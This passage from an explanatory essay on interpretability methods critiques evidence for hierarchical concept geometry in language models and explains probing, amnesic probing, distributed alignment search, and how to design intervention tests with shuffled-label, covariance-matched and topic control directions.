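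The right angles also depend on whitening. When Park and colleagues subtracted the average vector without whitening, the orthogonality disappeared. They treat this as support for their choice of coordinates, but the critics could equally take it as a sign that whitening produces much of the orthogonality. The model makes the same predictions in either set of coordinates, so its behaviour doesn't settle which angles are correct.

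### Siblings and added vectors

The results for siblings support Park and colleagues better. Siblings, such as "mammal" and "bird", have the same parent but few words in common. With real vectors, the cosine between siblings tended to be well above zero, and the overall pattern of cosines resembled distances in WordNet. With shuffled vectors, siblings were nearly orthogonal, while parents and children stayed similar, as expected if shared words cause the parent-child similarity. Siblings share so few words that their similarity must come mostly from the trained vectors.

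Park and colleagues also calculated the effect of adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" to the model's final vector. On average, the log-odds of animal words against plant words rose by 5.13, while those of reptile words against mammal words changed by only −0.06 (standard deviation 1.22 across pairs of words). Two other examples had the same pattern, with increases of 9.83 and 14.42 for the parent concepts.

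This looks like selective control, but the selectivity is the default in a whitened space. Along any direction unrelated to the two words, the change averages zero, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41. The increases for parent concepts need a baseline as well, because Park and colleagues measured them on the same words that they used to compute the direction. For two sets of 100 unrelated words each, the difference between the averages has a length of about

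$$\sqrt{2048\times\left(\tfrac{1}{100}+\tfrac{1}{100}\right)} = 6.4,$$

so adding it at unit length would raise the log-odds of one meaningless set over the other by 6.4. Larger sets would give smaller increases. The real directions may well do better than shuffled ones with sets of the same sizes, particularly in the third example, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

### What remains of the polytopes

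The polytope result is the weakest. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and four form a pyramid unless they lie on a plane. A handful of random points in 2,048 dimensions will almost never do either. Golechha and colleagues add that another random vector has almost no chance of landing inside the shape unless the number of categories is enormous. Since Park and colleagues define the polytope by its corners, almost any list of concepts will form a polytope, including the five nonsense categories.

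The paper also contains a more substantial theorem. If a model can give any combination of probabilities to "mammal", "bird" and "fish", the three concept vectors must form a triangle. If they were on a line, no push along that line could raise the probability of "fish" and leave the ratio of "mammal" to "bird" unchanged. The theorem is a reason to expect triangles from a flexible model, but because nonsense also produces triangles, finding one is hardly evidence of flexibility.

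In reply, Park shifts the emphasis to where individual words fall. In theory, the words in each category should cluster at its corner, but Park describes them as slightly dispersed in practice. The figure in the final paper still isn't a fair test, because it plots the same words that were used to determine the corners.

The size of the polytope could be more informative than its shape. After reading the critique, one person drew random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary and also got polytopes, but with corners closer to the centre than those for animals. We should expect this, because a whitened word vector typically has a length of about 45, while the average of 100 unrelated ones has a length of only about 4.5. Vectors that share a component cancel less, so the corners for a real category should be farther from the centre. Comparing these distances with those for random sets of the same sizes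 would test whether the categories are coherent.

Golechha and colleagues welcomed the new shuffled controls, but they still concluded in a later conference poster that random data can produce similar results. That conclusion holds for the polytopes and the original pictures but not for the held-out words and the siblings, where shuffled vectors gave clearly different results.

### The same geometry from word co-occurrence

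Even the surviving results may not need an explanation in terms of how a language model uses its concepts. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from a simpler fact. Words that are closer together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to occur near each other in text more often. After adjusting for how common each word is, they found that this tendency falls roughly exponentially with distance. For a small hierarchy of organisms, they fitted

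$$f(D) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235 D},$$

where $D$ is the number of links between two words in the tree. Each extra link reduces the association by about 71%.

They proved that the main directions of variation in vectors built from such a pattern come in a particular order. The first reflects how general each word is, the next separates large branches such as plants and animals, and later ones separate birds from fish or flowers from trees. Across many parts of WordNet, static word vectors built from real text and Gemma's whitened output vectors both matched this order much better than shuffled vectors did.

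Nava and Wyart then repeated Park and colleagues' orthogonality test with 70% samples. Vectors built from the fitted formula, without any language model, also gave cosines near zero between the parent and the step from parent to child. The angles weren't exactly 90 degrees, even without noise. Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry is "real and robust" but doesn't require a mechanism specific to hierarchies.

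This is good evidence that a simple pattern of associations can produce the geometry, but weaker evidence about where Gemma's geometry comes from. The formula takes WordNet distances as input, so the hierarchy was built in, and the main baseline for the orthogonality test was again a random parent. Nava and Wyart also acknowledge that their theory doesn't yet cover how transformers learn. Still, Gemma has one fixed output vector for each token, much like the static embeddings that Barenholtz used as a baseline, so it would be surprising if co-occurrence explained none of the structure of these vectors.

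The random-subset baseline also works for prompts. Suppose a researcher averages the representations of all 200 requests for advice to get a vector for "advice", averages the 50 comfort prompts among them to get one for "comfort", and finds that the step between the two vectors is orthogonal to "advice". The researcher should repeat the calculation with many random sets of 50 from the same 200 prompts. Most of those steps will probably be close to orthogonal to "advice" as well.

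## Testing whether the model uses the grouping

A probe can read information from a layer even if nothing later in the model depends on it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One version of the training data contained only past-tense sentences, so tense couldn't help with the task. Probes on a network trained on this version still identified the tense of new sentences 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing.

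Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, both scores fell to about 63%. In an artificial task, the networks compared the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings. Probes detected the "c" with accuracy well above chance, although it was noise.

These networks were simpler than transformers, and the experiments show only that the training task didn't require tense. Tense might still have affected the output in some arbitrary way when a network processed a present-tense sentence. To find out, a researcher has to change the activations.

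More recent models also show a gap between what a probe can decode and what influences behaviour. Eftekharizadeh added a hint to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. The hint changed the answer on 63.8% of questions in Llama-3.2-3B but only 29.7% in Llama-3.2-1B. It was almost equally decodable in the two models, with an $R^2$ of 0.955 and 0.941.

### How to run an intervention test

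Suppose a probe can distinguish "comfort" from "plan" prompts at some layer. The researcher can test whether the model uses this difference as follows:

1. Split the prompts into two sets, keeping each template within one set.
2. On the first set, choose the layer and estimate the direction that separates the groups. A simple choice is the average activation for plan prompts minus the average for comfort prompts, rescaled to a length of 1. Call it $v$.
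3. Write down the predicted change. For example, moving comfort prompts towards "plan" should produce more answers with numbered steps, without changing their subject or making them ungrammatical.
4. On the second set, edit the activations along $v$ and let the remaining layers run.
5. Measure the predicted behaviour, along with the behaviours that should stay the same.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with control directions. Compute the permutation p-value as usual, counting the directions fitted to shuffled labels that change the behaviour at least as much.

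If $h$ is the original activation vector and $s$ is the vector for another prompt, the usual edits are

$$\text{remove: } h-(h\cdot v)\,v, \qquad \text{steer: } h+\alpha v, \qquad \text{swap: } h+\big((s-h)\cdot v\big)\,v.$$

Removing a direction tests whether the model needs it, while steering along it tests whether it can control the output. A direction can pass one test and fail the other. Swaps between groups also need to be compared with swaps within a group, because inserting activations from any other prompt can change the output. When Eftekharizadeh copied whole components' activations from one stage of the task to another, the output moved by 0.194 if the source prompt had the same hint and by 0.189 if it had a different one.

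Zhao also removed the "state of mind" direction, but then tested only whether a new probe could still predict the score, so the experiment gives no evidence about whether the model uses that direction.

### Amnesic probing

The reasoning behind removal comes from Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), who argued in *Amnesic Probing* that if a model uses a property for a task, removing the property should make the model worse at the task. They trained linear classifiers to predict a grammatical property from BERT's last layer, removed the directions the classifiers used, and trained new classifiers on what was left. They repeated this until no classifier did clearly better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, compared with 94% of the time before the removal.

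| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine word category | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad word category | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

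Comparing each drop with its random control changes which property has the best evidence of use. Removing grammatical relations caused the largest drop, 87 points, but removing the same number of random directions caused a drop of 82. Either edit destroys nearly everything in BERT's 768-number vectors. Fine word categories have the best evidence, since removing them caused a drop 44 points larger than the random control did.

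Elazar and colleagues could easily decode phrase boundaries, but removing them didn't lower the model's accuracy when the word to be predicted was visible. When they hid that word, as in BERT's training, removing the boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, somewhat more than the random control did. They found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance to the task, but with only six properties, a rank correlation would have to be about 0.89 to be significant.

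An edit may also remove other properties that accompany the intended one. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its final step. Accuracy returned to nearly its original level or higher for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%. The check is helpful but lenient, because extra labels and retraining improved even the unedited model by 3 to 4 points.

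Five years later, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the test for the first three properties and showed how much the result depends on the removal method. With the original method, removing random directions now lowered accuracy more than removing the real ones for two of the three properties. For grammatical relations, accuracy was 8.7% after removing the real directions and 4.7% after removing random ones.

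That comparison was probably biased against the learned directions. The researchers removed 779 random directions from a space with 768 dimensions, which leaves nothing. The 779 learned directions must have spanned fewer than 768 dimensions, since some information survived. A control should therefore match the number of dimensions the edit removes, not the number of directions.

Two more precise methods removed only 41 directions for the same property, one per label. Mean projection, which removes differences between group averages, lowered accuracy to 79.5%, and LEACE, which is designed to remove all linear information about the labels, lowered it to 86.8%. Removing 41 random directions left it at about 94%. These results still support the claim that BERT uses grammatical relations, but the loss of accuracy fell from 87 points to between 7 and 15.

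If removing the property has no effect, the model may still use it. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, networks often contain several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, so when a researcher disables one, another can compensate. The model may also use a non-linear encoding of the property that these methods leave in place.

### Random, covariance-matched and shuffled-label directions

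The gap between 79.5% and 94% looks decisive, but removing a few random directions is a very weak control. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the activations and $d$ the number of dimensions. The variance of the activations along $v$ is $v^\top\Sigma v$. For an isotropic random direction, one that is equally likely to point any way, this averages

$$\mathbb{E}\big[v^\top\Sigma v\big]=\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{d}.$$

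With 4,096 dimensions, a random direction accounts for 0.024% of the total variance on average, while a direction fitted to a grouping might account for 4%. Removing the fitted direction would typically change the activations about 13 times as much as removing the random one, so a larger effect on the output would not be surprising.

Steering avoids this problem because adding $\alpha v$ moves the activations the same distance for every unit vector $v$. But a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given direction that the later layers respond to. With 4,096 dimensions, the component of the added vector along that direction is typically less than 2% of the vector's length.

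A covariance-matched direction is a random direction that is more likely to point where the activations vary most. The researcher draws a vector $z$ of independent standard normal numbers, computes $\Sigma^{1/2}z$ and rescales it to length 1. If one direction accounts for 20% of the variance and the rest is spread evenly over many others, a covariance-matched direction accounts for about 3% on average.

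A shuffled-label direction comes from running the entire fitting procedure on shuffled labels. It tests whether the procedure would find an effective direction even if the labels meant nothing. When $v$ is the difference between two group averages, this control is nearly the same as the covariance-matched one, because the averages of two random groups differ only by sampling noise, which has the same covariance as the activations. The two controls differ more when the fitting procedure is more elaborate or uses matched pairs.

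| Control direction | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Isotropic random | Any edit of this length would have the effect |
| Covariance-matched | Any direction in which the activations commonly vary would have it |
| Shuffled labels | The fitting procedure would produce it from meaningless labels |
| Fitted to topic or another rival grouping | Something that accompanies the grouping produces it |

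Eftekharizadeh's study used matched pairs, which helps explain why a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced most of the hint's effect in Llama-3.2-3B. Each pair contained two versions of the same question, with hints for different wrong answers, and the procedure fitted the direction to the differences between the versions. Scrambling the labels mixes up which answers the hints favoured, but the resulting direction is still a combination of differences between hints. The result therefore counts against the claim that the model uses this direction to track which answer the hint named, but it is weaker evidence against the model using information about the hint more generally. Removing the direction also moved the model's prediction only 0.28% as far as changing the hint did.

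Eftekharizadeh decided in advance that the control's effect, even at the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, had to be less than half the real direction's. Llama-3.2-1B passed on the swap test. However, the real direction had changed the activations about three times as much as the shuffled-label direction and twelve times as much as the covariance-matched one. Two directions of length 1 can produce edits of very different sizes, so researchers should measure and report the size of each edit. The test also needs new inputs. In the same model, removing the direction had a small but statistically clear effect in the data used to settle the design, but this effect disappeared in the test data.

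### Searching for an algorithm inside the network

Some researchers make the stronger claim that a network implements a particular algorithm in which the grouping is one step. For example, a simple algorithm for 27 + 64 = 91 adds the ones digits, records that it must carry a 1, and adds that 1 to the tens digits. If a model works this way, copying the "no carry" state from 18 + 11 into this sum should change the answer to 81.

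Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such a state. It learns an alignment map $\phi$, a reversible function that re-expresses the activations so that a few coordinates correspond to the algorithm's variable. It then swaps those coordinates between two inputs, converts the result back to ordinary activations, and runs the rest of the network. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The original version of DAS restricts $\phi$ to rotations.

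Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the method can succeed for any algorithm that solves the task. The proof needs these conditions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are
- no two inputs have the same activations at any layer
- every layer has some activations that would produce each possible output
- the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order
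- the network solves the task

This is because the activations identify the input exactly, so a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's answer itself and supply whatever activations make the network output that answer.

In experiments, training found such maps even in networks that fail the last condition. On a task about whether two pairs of items match in the same way, a flexible map scored over 80% on a small random network. Another task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. Flexible maps reached 100% on randomly initialised Pythia models, although only the larger trained models could do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on a fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own accuracy as it trained.

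The flexible maps failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that generalisation separates understanding a model from memorising patterns, and proponents of the method largely agree. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, with unrestricted maps, nearly every network implements nearly every algorithm. They don't consider this a disaster, because the map does give control over the network. In their view, an implementation explains something only if it helps to predict what the network will do in new cases. For example, a child who compares faces by judging them "same" or "different" should be able to compare arrows that way too.

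This defence requires researchers to test an alignment after finding it, which seems right. A high DAS score reported alone therefore supports a much weaker claim than "the model works this way".

### Restricted maps and their baselines

DAS with rotations does better against simple baselines. *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* repeated a well-known experiment on a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The proposed algorithm has two variables: whether the sentences contain a negation, and how their key words are related. These were the accuracies:

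- trained model, correct algorithm: 0.952 (the best of three runs)
- shuffled answers: 0.507
- random variables: 0.503
- random weights: 0.36 to 0.39

Randomising BERT's final classifier barely affected the score, but randomising the last layer as well lowered it to 0.68.

Some of these tests were easy to pass. The networks with randomised layers scored 0.333 on the task, which suggests that they gave the same answer to every input. If so, no swap could have much effect, whether or not the map was too flexible. Shuffled answers also automatically lead to a chance score on new examples, as they do with probes. The map's failure to fit them in training is more informative. Its loss stayed at 680, compared with 77 for the correct algorithm. The author acknowledges testing only obviously wrong algorithms and suggests trying plausible ones.

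In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that no competent model of English should follow, using "is" after "the man" and "are" after "the woman". Their map was only slightly more flexible than a rotation, since it could also stretch and skew two coordinates. On new sentences, swapping the "gender" coordinate strongly affected which verb Pythia-1b gave a higher probability.

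The map had joined two unrelated directions. Suppose that $u_D$ separates men from women, $u_S$ controls the verb, and the two are perpendicular. Let $v=(u_D+u_S)/\sqrt2$. If two prompts differ only by $\delta$ along $u_D$, a swap along $v$ changes the activations by

$$(\delta\,u_D\cdot v)\,v=\tfrac{\delta}{2}\,(u_D+u_S).$$

Half of the difference in gender shifts the verb. A rotation can also have this effect, and stretching the coordinates makes the shift larger.

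The same thing happened with a plausible algorithm, addition by carrying. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and the slightly more flexible map found coordinates that controlled the carried 1. But the model hardly depended on them, since its accuracy was still 98.8% after they were removed, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random pairs of dimensions. The researchers note that another pathway may have compensated. Through these coordinates, the information about carrying also changed sums by amounts other than 10, which a carried 1 would not do.

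These maps worked on held-out inputs of the same kind, so success on an ordinary test set isn't enough to show that the model uses the proposed variable. It helps to test new kinds of input, remove the direction as well as swap it, and try a rule we have no reason to expect the model to follow.

### What a positive result has to show

Suppose the researcher adds the comfort-to-plan direction to the activations for 25 held-out comfort prompts from new templates, using the same edit size for every control:

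| Direction added | Answers with numbered steps |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Isotropic random | 11% |
| Covariance-matched, average | 22% |
| Shuffled labels, average of 99 | 23% |
| Illness-to-money | 49% |
| Comfort-to-plan | 55% |

If none of the 99 shuffled-label directions reaches 55%, the p-value is 0.01. But a direction fitted to topic produces 39 of the 45 extra points, and 25 prompts are too few to rule out chance for the remaining 6. The model appears to use some information in this direction, but that information could easily be topic.

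The researcher can then refit the direction on a crossed set of prompts, in which every type of advice-seeker asks about every topic. For the results to support the claim that the model uses the difference between comfort and plan, adding the new direction should still produce more numbered steps on templates that weren't used to fit it. The increase should be clearly larger than the shuffled-label and topic directions produce with edits of similar size, and the answers should keep their subject and remain fluent. If removing the direction from plan prompts also makes numbered steps less common, by more than removing the control directions does, that is evidence that the model relies on the direction without steering.
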